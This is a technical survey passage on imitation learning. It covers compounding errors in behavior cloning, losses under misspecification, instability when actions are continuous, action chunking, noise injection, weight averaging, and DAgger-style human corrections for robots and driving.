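Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the intermediate steps written out. Their noisy demonstrator had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation, in which a demonstrator model scores text that the imitator has generated, both learned nothing from it in over a million interactions. A modified method, in which the imitator always wrote its most probable token during training, reached perfect accuracy. With a clean demonstrator, cloning learned fastest of all, as expected from the theorem of Foster and colleagues.

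Continuous actions also limit the guarantee. The Hellinger distance between two deterministic policies, like the count of wrong actions, is at its maximum even if their steering angles always differ by only a hundredth of a degree. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the guarantee vacuous for deterministic demonstrators with continuous actions, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) makes the same point. Walker2d had such a demonstrator, so it is unclear how much of its flat curve the theorem explains. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with H even when the training problem is easy.

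### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Realizability is the premise most likely to fail. A small language model cannot represent everything a large one does, and no model represents all the people who wrote its training text. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse training then does than the best available policy. They look for a guarantee of the form

D²(imitator) ≤ C · D²(best available policy) + an error that vanishes with more data

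An approximation factor C of 1 means that, given enough data, training does as well as the best available policy. With the logarithmic loss, C grows at least in proportion to H.

A version of their worked example shows why. Each prompt calls for an answer of 1,000 letters. The demonstrator writes only a's, except on a rare kind of prompt, 1 in 10,000, where it writes only b's. The learner chooses between two candidates. The first is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives the letter b a 1% chance at each step. The second is perfect on the rare prompts, but on 46% of all prompts it has a 20% chance of getting the first letter wrong.

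| Candidate | Answers that differ from the demonstrator's | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the rare prompts | 0.01% | 0.46 nats |
| Often gets the first letter wrong | 9.2% | 0.10 nats |

The logarithmic loss selects the second candidate, which is wrong about 900 times as often as the first. More data only makes this choice more certain. A rare answer counts as at most one error for the first candidate, but the loss adds 4.6 nats for each of the answer's thousand letters. If the answers were shorter than about 223 letters, the same loss would select the first candidate.

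Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is roughly H · log W for the logarithmic loss, where W is the largest factor by which the demonstrator's probability for an action can exceed a candidate's. W is 100 in the example. If W is unlimited, C can be infinite, because a single demonstrated action to which a candidate gives zero probability rules that candidate out. C also grows as the allowed chance of failure shrinks.

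Two changes to training remove these extra factors. Training several policies on separate parts of the data and comparing them on the rest removes the dependence on the chance of failure. Mixing a small share of the demonstrator's probabilities into those of each candidate policy removes the dependence on W, because no single action can then have a very large loss. Mixing requires access to the demonstrator's probabilities, so it suits distillation but not a human demonstrator. With both changes, C grows in proportion to H, apart from logarithmic factors.

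Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method which fits the policy one step at a time can do fundamentally better in the worst case, even if it knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The example behind this proof is extreme. It uses a separate policy for each step, and the best available policy has a squared distance of only 2^(−H) from the demonstrator. For 1,000 steps that is about 10^(−301), and even a thousand times that is negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger example as an open question. The letter example is better evidence of a practical problem, though it concerns only the logarithmic loss.

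### Avoiding the growth, at a price

There is enough information in the recordings to keep C constant. A method called the ρ-estimator compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded run it takes the ratio x of the two whole-run probabilities and converts it to a score that always lies between −1 and 1:

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

It then selects the candidate that does best in its least favorable comparison. In the letter example, the rare prompts count against the first candidate by at most 0.0001 on average, while its rival's common mistakes count in the first candidate's favor by about 0.026, so the method correctly picks the first. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the method's factor C does not grow with H and that the method needs about as much data as ordinary cloning.

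Comparing two candidates this way is easy, but a neural network has too many possible settings to compare in pairs. The score also depends on the whole run, so it can't be split into a sum over steps as the logarithmic loss can. Other methods may face a similar difficulty. Rohatgi and colleagues study simple sequence models that choose each token by a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume that no fast algorithm can find a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, a standard problem in cryptography. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep C constant for these models, or even limit it to very slow growth with H. A factor of √H remains possible, and the proof does not cover learners that can see the demonstrator's probabilities.

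More computing time allows a partial improvement. Splitting a sequence into blocks of K tokens and applying a version of the ρ-estimator to each block reduces C to the order of H/K. The proof covers the same simple models with only two possible tokens. For 1,000 tokens, blocks of 10 would reduce C from the order of 1,000 to the order of 100, but computing time grows exponentially with block size.

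Ordinary cloning can also work well under misspecification. Foster and colleagues show that the run length does not multiply the error if some available policy is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, a measure that becomes huge when a policy makes any of the demonstrator's runs far too improbable. The first candidate in the letter example does not meet this condition because of the rare prompts, and neither would a small model that occasionally gives almost no probability to a long, correct answer.

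Letting the learner act during training may also avoid the problem. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and then searches for a policy that earns it. The paper proves that an efficient form of this search avoids compounding errors if the policy class meets a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Sriraman and colleagues provide some evidence from language models, using a model with 270 million parameters that learned grade-school mathematics from one with a billion. The smaller model presumably could not represent the larger one exactly. Even without added noise, every method that trained on the smaller model's own answers did substantially better than cloning. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interaction can improve on the factor of H in general.

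## Why continuous control is harder than discrete choice

The guarantees for discrete actions depend on exact matches with the demonstrator, which are almost impossible when the action is a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, shows this with an easy learning problem. The situation is a single number between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator's action never changes faster than that number does. From n noise-free examples, a learner can reduce its average error to the order of 1/n. But in the worst case, its prediction for a new situation has no chance of being exactly right, however large n is. Faithful copying of continuous actions therefore depends on whether small differences from the demonstrator stay small.

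### How feedback magnifies a deviation

Suppose a car is x millimeters from the center of a road that is slightly lower in the middle. If nobody steers, the slope removes a tenth of the offset at each step. Steering adds an amount u:

next x = 0.9x + u

The demonstrator steers back with u = −0.4x, which halves the offset x at every step. But if the car stayed exactly in the center in every recording, x and u were always 0, and the rule u = 0.2x fits the data just as well. An imitator that learns this rule multiplies its offset by 1.1 at each step, so an offset of 0.1 millimeters grows to 12 millimeters after 50 steps and to 1.4 meters after 100.

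A real imitator also keeps making new errors. If each step adds an error of size e, the offset after 100 steps is e · (1.1^100 − 1)/0.1, or about 138,000e. With the demonstrator's corrections, the offset would never exceed 2e.

Greater accuracy delays failure only slightly. Halving the initial offset delays the car hitting the curb by only about 7 steps, and making it 100 times smaller delays it by about 48. By contrast, under the H²e bound for discrete actions, halving the error rate allows runs to be 41% longer for the same loss, regardless of their original length.

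The car and the road are stable by themselves here. The instability comes from the imitator's reactions to its own deviations.

### A theorem about stable worlds

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that no training method can reliably avoid rules like u = 0.2x if it learns from demonstrations alone and produces a smooth policy without memory. This holds even in very stable worlds.

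To define stability, take two runs in the same world, with situations x and x′ and actions u and u′. The world is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, after t steps,

distance between the runs ≤ C · ρ^t · (initial distance) + C · Σ (over steps k = 1 to t) ρ^(t−k) · |u_k − u′_k|

The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. The theorem assumes this both when nobody reacts to the situation and when the demonstrator is in control. It also assumes that the demonstrator and the world are deterministic and respond smoothly.

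Let ε be the error that a good learner can reach in the demonstrator's situations after n demonstrations. The paper constructs a family of problems in which every learner of the kind described has, on at least one of them, an expected loss of at least the order of

min( 1.05^H · ε , 1/(M·L²) )

Here L limits how fast the imitator's action can change with the situation, and M limits how fast that rate can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The guaranteed growth stops at the second term. The theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning and learners that know the cost function, as long as they cannot act in the world or question the demonstrator.

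The proof uses two worlds that look identical in the recordings. Each has a situation with two coordinates, y and z, and an action with two parts, u and v. For one choice of the paper's parameter, they are:

- World 1: next y = 1.4y + 0.6z + u, and next z = −0.6y + 0.2z + v
- World 2: next y = −0.9y + 0.6z + u, and next z = 0.2z + v

Both worlds are stable without any control. In World 1, y would grow on its own, but it pushes z in the opposite direction, and z then pulls y back. In both worlds the demonstrator responds to z with u = −0.6z, which cancels the effect of z on y. The demonstrator's response to y differs between the worlds, but the relevant recordings start with y = 0 and the demonstrator keeps it there. The recordings therefore show how to respond to z but not to y.

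An imitator that copies the response to z also removes the pull that kept y stable in World 1. If it sets u = ay − 0.6z for some constant a, each step multiplies y by 1.4 + a in World 1 and by −0.9 + a in World 2.

| Imitator's response to y | Factor per step in World 1 | Factor per step in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = −1.4, as the demonstrator does in World 1 | 0 | −2.3 |
| a = 0.9, as the demonstrator does in World 2 | 2.3 | 0 |
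| a = 0, no response | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| a = −0.25, the best compromise | 1.15 | −1.15 |

The two factors always differ by 2.3, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Even the best compromise multiplies a deviation by about 1.2 million over 100 steps.

The deviation comes from a second kind of demonstration that starts in a different region. There the demonstrator's action follows a complicated curve and brings y exactly to 0, while the imitator misses by about ε. The imitator could keep this error from growing by doing nothing, since both worlds are stable, but then it would not copy the demonstrator's response to z.

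A learner given the identity of its world could reject every policy that makes that world unstable. The paper shows that its loss would then be at most its training error times a constant that does not grow with H.

In simulations of a system built on this construction, ordinary cloning got worse in rollouts as training continued, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over long runs, random actions did better than every trained policy because they did not react to deviations, which the system's stable dynamics then removed.

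### Which policies escape

The proof requires a smooth policy that has no memory and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the situation. The construction fails without all three conditions. The paper explains this with a simpler world in which the next x is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where ρ > 1 is known but the sign is unknown.

A policy with memory can compare its last action with the result, work out the sign and cancel the deviation. A policy that alternates between u = ρx and u = −ρx doesn't need to work out the sign, because one of the two is right. Choosing between them by coin flip also works in most runs. The chance that the deviation remains after 10 steps is about 1 in 1,000, but in those runs it becomes very large. A deterministic policy without memory can succeed by switching between the two responses over ever narrower bands around zero, which makes it extremely jagged.

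These strategies work because there are only two possible worlds, both simple. For worlds that can be unstable without control, the paper proves growth on the order of 2^H for every method that learns only from recordings, with or without memory. The proof requires a situation with enough coordinates, about 43 for a run of 100 steps.

Better data can avoid this result. If the situations the demonstrator visits are spread smoothly in every direction, and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, the loss of ordinary cloning is at most on the order of H times its training error. A very precise demonstrator produces little of this spread.

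### Action chunking and stabilizing controllers

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, sufficiently long chunks ensure that the robot's deviation from the demonstrator does not grow exponentially, if the world is stable without feedback. The robot does not react to its deviation during a chunk, so it cannot make the deviation grow by reacting wrongly.

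The car on the dished road shows why the length of the chunk matters. Suppose the imitator plans ten actions at once. It starts with the same wrong response of 0.2x, but each later action in the plan is half the one before, as the demonstrator's corrections would be. The slope then has time to pull the car back toward the middle, and after ten steps the offset is about 52% of its original size. With three-step chunks, the offset would still grow by 3% per chunk. On a road that is higher in the middle, the car would drift outward during every chunk, so chunking would not keep the offset from growing.

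Low-level controllers can provide the stability that chunking needs. In many robots, the learned policy chooses only a target position, and a simple, fast controller moves the arm toward it, so deviations from the target shrink without the policy's help. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) combines stabilizing controllers with noise added to the training data to obtain a guarantee for imitation. However, a controller that stabilizes the arm may not stabilize objects the arm is carrying, such as a stack of plates.

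### Adding noise to demonstrations

When the system is not stable by itself, the demonstrations have to change. One way is to disturb the demonstrator's actions slightly while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The system then leaves its usual path, and the recordings show how the demonstrator brings it back. In the two-world example, a small push to y would reveal how the demonstrator responds, and that response would show which of the two worlds it is.

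In 2017, Laskey and colleagues proposed DART, a method of this kind. It adjusts the noise to resemble the imitator's errors, which usually means training an imitator and recording again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that random noise of a fixed size is enough to avoid exponential error growth, without querying the demonstrator again. The noise enters through the actions, as the imitator's errors do, so it moves the system in the directions those errors would and doesn't need to reach every possible situation. The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator can recover from disturbances.

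The paper also tested this on simulated robots. Sufficiently large noise did about as well as more complicated interactive methods on the two-legged HalfCheetah, and fixed noise was more reliable than either DART or DAgger on a humanoid. The method is harder to use with a human surgeon or a car in traffic, because a disturbance large enough to be informative may also be dangerous.

### What chunking does for robot arms

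Two studies from August 2026 question whether stability is the main reason that chunking helps in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared chunking with simpler alternatives. The most informative was a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and does not commit to a sequence of actions. If chunking helped only by reducing the number of decisions or by keeping successive actions consistent, a delayed policy should not share the benefit.

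The delayed policy did better than chunking on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, but worse on Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best delay or chunk length found for each method.

| Task | New action from each observation | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking policies combined |
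|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |

Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation can help partly because human demonstrators use memory. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused after reaching the handle, and a single image taken during the pause does not show how long the pause has lasted. An image from before the pause is a better guide to when it will end. Across Libero-90, the human's action was easiest to predict from an observation ten steps (about half a second) old.

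The other reason is that the robot had drifted less when the older observation was made. For smooth, deterministic worlds, Lazzati and colleagues prove that either chunking or a delay of k steps reduces the worst-case growth from 2^H to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10^30 to 3 × 10^10, still far too large to be a useful guarantee. If the policy gives absolute target positions and the arm reaches them almost immediately, their estimates are much lower, on the order of H² without a delay and H²/k with one.

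They propose that chunking helps on Robomimic because the policy acts like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose combined answer is better than a typical member's. During training, the policy learns to predict the same action from the current observation and from earlier ones. The researchers tested this explanation by randomly choosing the delay between observation and action at each step, and performance came close to that of chunking on every task. Three tasks on a real robot arm showed the same pattern. But averaging the predictions from different delays, a standard way to use an ensemble, reached only 42.2% on Tool Hang, so the ensemble explanation seems incomplete.

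The results also depend on how often the robot acts. The main experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, perhaps because people change their minds much less often than that.

### Does memory matter more than compounding error?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, give more weight to the demonstrator's memory. Their policies took the two latest camera frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before the policy predicted again from new frames. With human demonstrators, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With programmed demonstrators that acted only on what was currently visible, predicting again after every action was best or nearly so. When the researchers added hidden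 plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to one of these programs, carrying out more actions between predictions became useful again.

They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on a furniture assembly task. If compounding error were the main reason to carry out long action sequences, more data or corrective data should make shorter sequences work better. With only 100 demonstrations, carrying out four actions at a time worked best even when the demonstrator was memoryless, as the compounding-error account predicts. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made little further difference to the best sequence length.

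The corrective data came from a variant of DAgger in which the simulation was reset to a moment before each failure and the demonstrator took over. Three rounds of 40 corrections caused only a slight shift toward shorter sequences for the memoryless demonstrator and no noticeable shift for the one with memory. The corrections fixed missed insertions and similar errors, but the robot still repeated alignment movements without moving on. The corrections contained the same kinds of hidden pauses as the original demonstrations, so a policy with two frames could not learn from them when to stop waiting.

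Policies worked better with a longer history. With 1,000 programmed demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On a real robot that had to tip one pill out of a bottle, the best result rose from 75% with two frames to 90% with eight, and the best number of actions to carry out at a time fell from eight to two. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

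The evidence conflicts on how much memory explains the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a task's demonstrations relied on memory and how much chunking helped. The 2025 paper on chunking and noise found that longer sequences helped on Tool Hang when the demonstrator was deterministic and memoryless. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this experiment may have had too little data. They add that its demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only the successes could have made the recorded behavior depend on hidden information.

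None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the worst case. A robot arm with a good controller and several hundred demonstrations may be far from that case.

### Nearly equal losses, very different rollouts

Instability also makes it hard to know when to stop training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained imitators of simulated walking robots under very favorable conditions. The demonstrators were deterministic neural networks that the imitators could represent, and they provided 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The error on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the reward in rollouts swung widely, even between versions of the policy that were one update apart.

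The swings came from the training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small random batch of examples and so leaves some random error in the weights. The swings continued even with new demonstrations at every training step, so a shortage of data did not cause them.

The car on the dished road shows how a tiny change can matter this much. At an offset of 0.1 millimeters, the outputs of the rules u = 0.05x and u = 0.15x differ by a hundredth of a millimeter. But the first rule multiplies the offset by 0.95 at each step, while the second multiplies it by 1.05. After 100 steps, the first car has almost no offset left and the second has 130 times its original offset. Random updates can move a policy back and forth across the boundary between shrinking and growing offsets with almost no effect on its training loss.

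Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training setup. Changing the network's design or adding standard regularization did not solve the problem. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate did reduce the swings, but they slowed training. The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights and use that as the policy:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

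With γ = 0.001, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates, so much of their random error cancels out. Averaging reduced the swings in every control setup the researchers tried and never lowered performance. Some tasks, including the simulated humanoid, had milder swings even without averaging. Averaging cannot supply corrections that the demonstrations lack, so it would not help an imitator distinguish between the two worlds in the theorem.

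The researchers found a similar sensitivity in a language model with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They had it continue a story about a boy, a dog and a ball, always choosing the most probable next token. In some versions of the model, the boy and the dog fought over the ball, while in others only a few updates away, they shared it. Averaging the model's weights reduced the fluctuations in its loss and improved its predictions on new text. The researchers measured how much the stories differed, so the experiment does not show that any version wrote worse ones.

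## Asking the demonstrator to correct the learner's own mistakes

The most direct way to get corrections that the recordings lack is to let the imitator make mistakes and ask the demonstrator what to do about them. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, DAgger, which is short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy.
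3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would take in each situation that came up, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data collected so far, and go back to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the policy that agrees best with the demonstrator in new runs.

The imitator's actions determine where each run goes, and the demonstrator's answers serve only as labels. In an optional variant, the demonstrator acts in the imitator's place at each step with some probability, which shrinks from round to round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never reach. The probability has to become very small before the imitator alone controls the runs. Even at 0.001 per step, the demonstrator acts at least once in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps.

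In the version of the fork problem where the ditch has an easy way out, the clone lost 99.9 points on average because no recording showed the ditch. Under DAgger, the imitator lands in the ditch about once in ten runs, and the demonstrator then labels the way out. Even if the imitator keeps taking the wrong turn 10% of the time, it now loses only one point each time, or 0.1 points per run on average.

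### Why the loss grows only linearly

When the demonstrator can recover from any single mistake with little loss of performance, the imitator performs worse than the demonstrator by at most u · H · e′, where u is the recoverability constant and e′ is the imitator's error rate in its own situations. But retraining changes those situations, so a new policy could fit every label collected so far and still fail in situations it hasn't seen.

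Ross and colleagues prove that this cannot go on indefinitely. They treat the rounds as a problem in online learning, where a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only then finds out how that policy is scored. In round i the learner commits to policy π_i. The loss L_i(π) of any policy π is its error, relative to the demonstrator, in the situations that π_i reached. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

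regret = (1/N) · Σ L_i(π_i) − min over π of (1/N) · Σ L_i(π)

For a no-regret algorithm, this difference shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the losses are. Training on all past data is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, so it changes the policy less.

L_i(π_i) measures how badly π_i does in its own situations, so it bounds e′ for that policy. Write ε for the average loss of the best policy in hindsight. The N policies then have an average loss of ε plus the regret, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. For that policy,

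extra cost ≤ u · H · (ε + regret)

The regret falls roughly as 1/N, so after on the order of u · H rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, it adds only a constant to the cost. The remaining term, u · H · ε, grows in proportion to H as long as ε stays fixed and mistakes stay easy to recover from.

The proof requires far more data than people use. With u = 5 and H = 1,000, it requires on the order of 5,000 rounds, each with unlimited runs. With one run per round, it requires on the order of u²H² rounds, or 25 million, though Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis to lower this number. The loss of a neural network is also not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover most current imitators.

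ε can also be larger than the error rate in the demonstrator's own situations. To make it small, a single policy has to agree with the demonstrator everywhere that the N policies went, including the odd places that only the early ones visited. If no available policy can do that, further rounds do not help.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The imitator used a linear rule to choose a steering angle five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Plain cloning did not improve with more recorded laps, as in the similar racing game from *An Invitation to Imitation*. With an earlier method, which switches at random between policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.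 With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each round used one lap of about 1,000 images, so 15 rounds took about 50 minutes of driving.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate each move's consequences. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its recordings contained no examples of getting away from an obstacle once Mario was pressed against it, and the clone often got stuck there. After 20 rounds of 5,000 labels each, DAgger's policy covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. It reached 3,030 when the program also took half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, perhaps because this freed Mario from obstacles and produced more varied data. The imitator's only inputs were features of the screen and its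 own recent actions, which may partly explain the remaining gap.

In a third test, the imitator read handwritten words, using each letter it guessed to help predict the next. Accuracy was 82% without the previous letter and 83.6% when training always supplied the correct one. DAgger, which trained the imitator with its own guesses as the previous letters, reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because the previous letter is only a small part of the input.

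### When the demonstrator is a person

People are less suited to labeling than a planning program, which can label 100,000 moments of Mario without fatigue and gives the same labels whether or not they control the game. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feedback from the machine they control. If the steering wheel has no effect on the car, the driver gets no feedback. If it works only some of the time, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may overcorrect or gradually adopt different habits. The labels then no longer show how the person normally drives. Letting the person control the car more of the time improves the labels, but it also makes the method more like ordinary cloning.

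While the demonstrator is providing corrections, a half-trained policy is driving a real car, which is dangerous. Alternating control between the policy and the demonstrator can increase the danger, because switching can make the car unstable even when each driver alone would keep it stable.

Corrections also take up people's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) write in *LazyDAgger* that each intervention interrupts the supervisor's other work, causes a delay when control switches, and takes time to carry out.

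### Taking over and asking for help

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, gives the person full control during corrections. The person watches the imitator drive and takes the wheel when the car seems to be getting into danger. After steering back to safety, the person presses a button to return control. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars as obstacles. Every method started from the same clone, trained on 10,000 labels, and received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the person had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this happened because the person's labels got worse.

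The researchers also tried the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles. The clone left the road six times and collided once, while DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once. HG-DAgger's policy did neither, and it steered more like the human than DAgger's policy did. They consider this too little data for a firm conclusion.

Takeovers weaken the theoretical case for the method. The no-regret proof counts errors in every situation the imitator reaches, but a person who intervenes only in danger labels only some of those situations. The imitator can keep deviating in ways the person tolerates, so it may learn to drive safely without copying the person faithfully. Kelly and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable where people cannot recognize danger and react quickly.

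Some methods have the robot ask for help so that the person does not have to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues trained a group of networks and used their disagreement as a measure of doubt. They set a threshold based on how much the networks disagreed when people took over. When the final policy started close to obstacles in simulation, it had about 0.6 collisions per kilometer if its initial doubt was below the threshold and 7.5 if it was above. Doubt therefore helped predict collisions, but a policy that asked for help only above the threshold would still have crashed often.

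Later methods refine when the robot asks for help. LazyDAgger aims to reduce switches between robot and human. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), the robot in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failure. All of these methods can miss a mistake that the robot makes confidently.

### Corrections in current robot training

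Human corrections produced large gains in several robot studies from 2026. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a mobile two-armed robot to fold clothes (*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, 2026). *Pixel-UMI* (2026) and *Recova* (2026) cover other multi-step tasks.

| Study | Tasks | Measure | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
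| Xu, Li and colleagues | Folding clothes | Success rate | 58% | 74%, 82% and 93% after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
| *Pixel-UMI* | Folding a box, hanging up a jacket | Average share of the task completed | 6.8% | 50.7% and 79.8% after rounds 1 and 2 |
| *Recova* | Stacking rings, packing a pencil box, two mahjong tasks | Success rate | 23.8% | 77.5% |

Xu, Li and colleagues also tested the effect of adding demonstrations. Success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. They conclude that the remaining failures came from situations that demonstrators do not reach. The comparison with corrections is suggestive, but the corrections started from a different policy, with 58% success, rather than the one that had stopped improving. The paper reports results for corrections per round rather than per hour, so we cannot tell which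 approach takes less human time.

*Recova* reports a 14-minute session in which four robot stations worked at once and the policy completed 22 of 31 attempts by itself. People controlled the robots for 11% of the combined time, or about 6 of 56 minutes, which is equivalent to one person spending 44% of the session at the controls, not counting time spent watching. On one mahjong task, people took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven attempts are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help, because a robot that needed help a quarter of the time could plausibly complete seven in a row without a takeover.

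Results also depend on which parts of a corrected run go into the training data. In *Pixel-UMI*, a policy trained on whole corrected runs completed 79.8% of the task, compared with 69.8% for one trained on the human interventions alone. The improvement does not necessarily mean the robot acts more like the person, because whole runs also train the policy on the robot's own actions.

The corrections can be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats human interventions on humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad, because such robots are hard to control remotely. It cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can make the robot's hand jump. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) has the person nudge the robot without fully interrupting it, and trains a second policy to add these small corrections to the first policy's actions. It advises waiting until the first policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time.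 The *Pixel-UMI* policy started lower and still improved greatly, so this is not a general minimum.

Training on new corrections can also make the learner worse at skills it already has. To prevent this, Xu, Li and colleagues trained on equal numbers of corrected runs and original demonstrations. They guaranteed each of the ten sub-tasks at least 5% of the corrections and gave the remaining half mostly to the sub-tasks where the robot failed most often.

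### The worst case and the replies to it

Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that asking the demonstrator questions cannot improve the worst case. In their construction, the demonstrator's action always leads to a randomly chosen situation, while any other action leads to a dead end that earns nothing. The right action can differ from step to step. At any given step, most situations are rare enough that each has about a 37% chance of never coming up in N runs.

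The learner can ask the demonstrator what to do at every step, but if it takes any other action, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that run. Its best strategy is to follow the demonstrator's answers throughout, which gives it the same data as an equal number of ordinary recordings. With ten rare situations, two possible actions and 10,000 runs, a learner that guesses in unseen situations loses about 87 steps out of 1,000 on average. If the runs are twice as long, it loses about 327 steps out of 2,000, nearly four times as many.

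Several of the same researchers answered this objection a year later. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues call the earlier example pathological because even the demonstrator cannot leave the dead end, whereas a good driver can usually recover from a local mistake. They prove that when the recoverability constant is u, a learner that asks questions can limit its loss to the order of u · S · H/N, where S is the number of situations. A learner that only has recordings can still lose on the order of S · H²/N.

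This advantage depends on the demonstrator following a separate rule at each step. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, though how much depends on the problem.

Asking the demonstrator questions likely gives better coverage per label. In Li and Zhang's analysis, learning from questions takes fewer labeled situations than learning from recordings when recovery is easy. They also propose a hybrid method that first uses recordings to rule out policies that contradict the demonstrator, then asks questions only to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is not much worse than the guarantee for the better source alone, and in one constructed example it needs far fewer labels than either. The recordings show the imitator how to reach the parts of the task where questions are useful.

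Asking the demonstrator for corrections can also help when no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator everywhere. Spencer and colleagues argue that such a learner needs the demonstrator's help if it reaches places the recordings do not cover. The kart experiment is probably an example, since a linear rule applied to a tiny image is unlikely to reproduce all of a person's steering. Training on labels from the kart's own laps made the rule steer well where the kart went.

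The demonstrator's labels cannot supply information missing from the imitator's observations, such as the length of a pause in Zeng and colleagues' furniture assembly experiments.

### What the demonstrator must do after deployment

In theory, the demonstrator can leave once DAgger's training ends. The guarantee then covers runs of the same length, in the same world and with the same kinds of starting situations as in training. Robots rarely stay in those conditions. Xu, Li and colleagues found that a policy could succeed more than 95% of the time under familiar conditions, but 85% of the time when the material's size and color and the robot's starting position changed slightly. Larger changes may lead to mistakes that nobody has yet corrected.

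Rare mistakes are a problem even if nothing changes. A wrong turn that happens in one run out of ten soon appears in the training runs, but one that happens in one run out of 10,000 takes 10,000 runs on average to appear, and the demonstrator cannot label its consequences before then. If the mistake is irreversible, a label afterward comes too late for that run, so someone has to notice the danger in advance and take over. As failures become rarer, the person makes fewer corrections but still has to watch just as much, unless the robot can reliably detect when it needs help.

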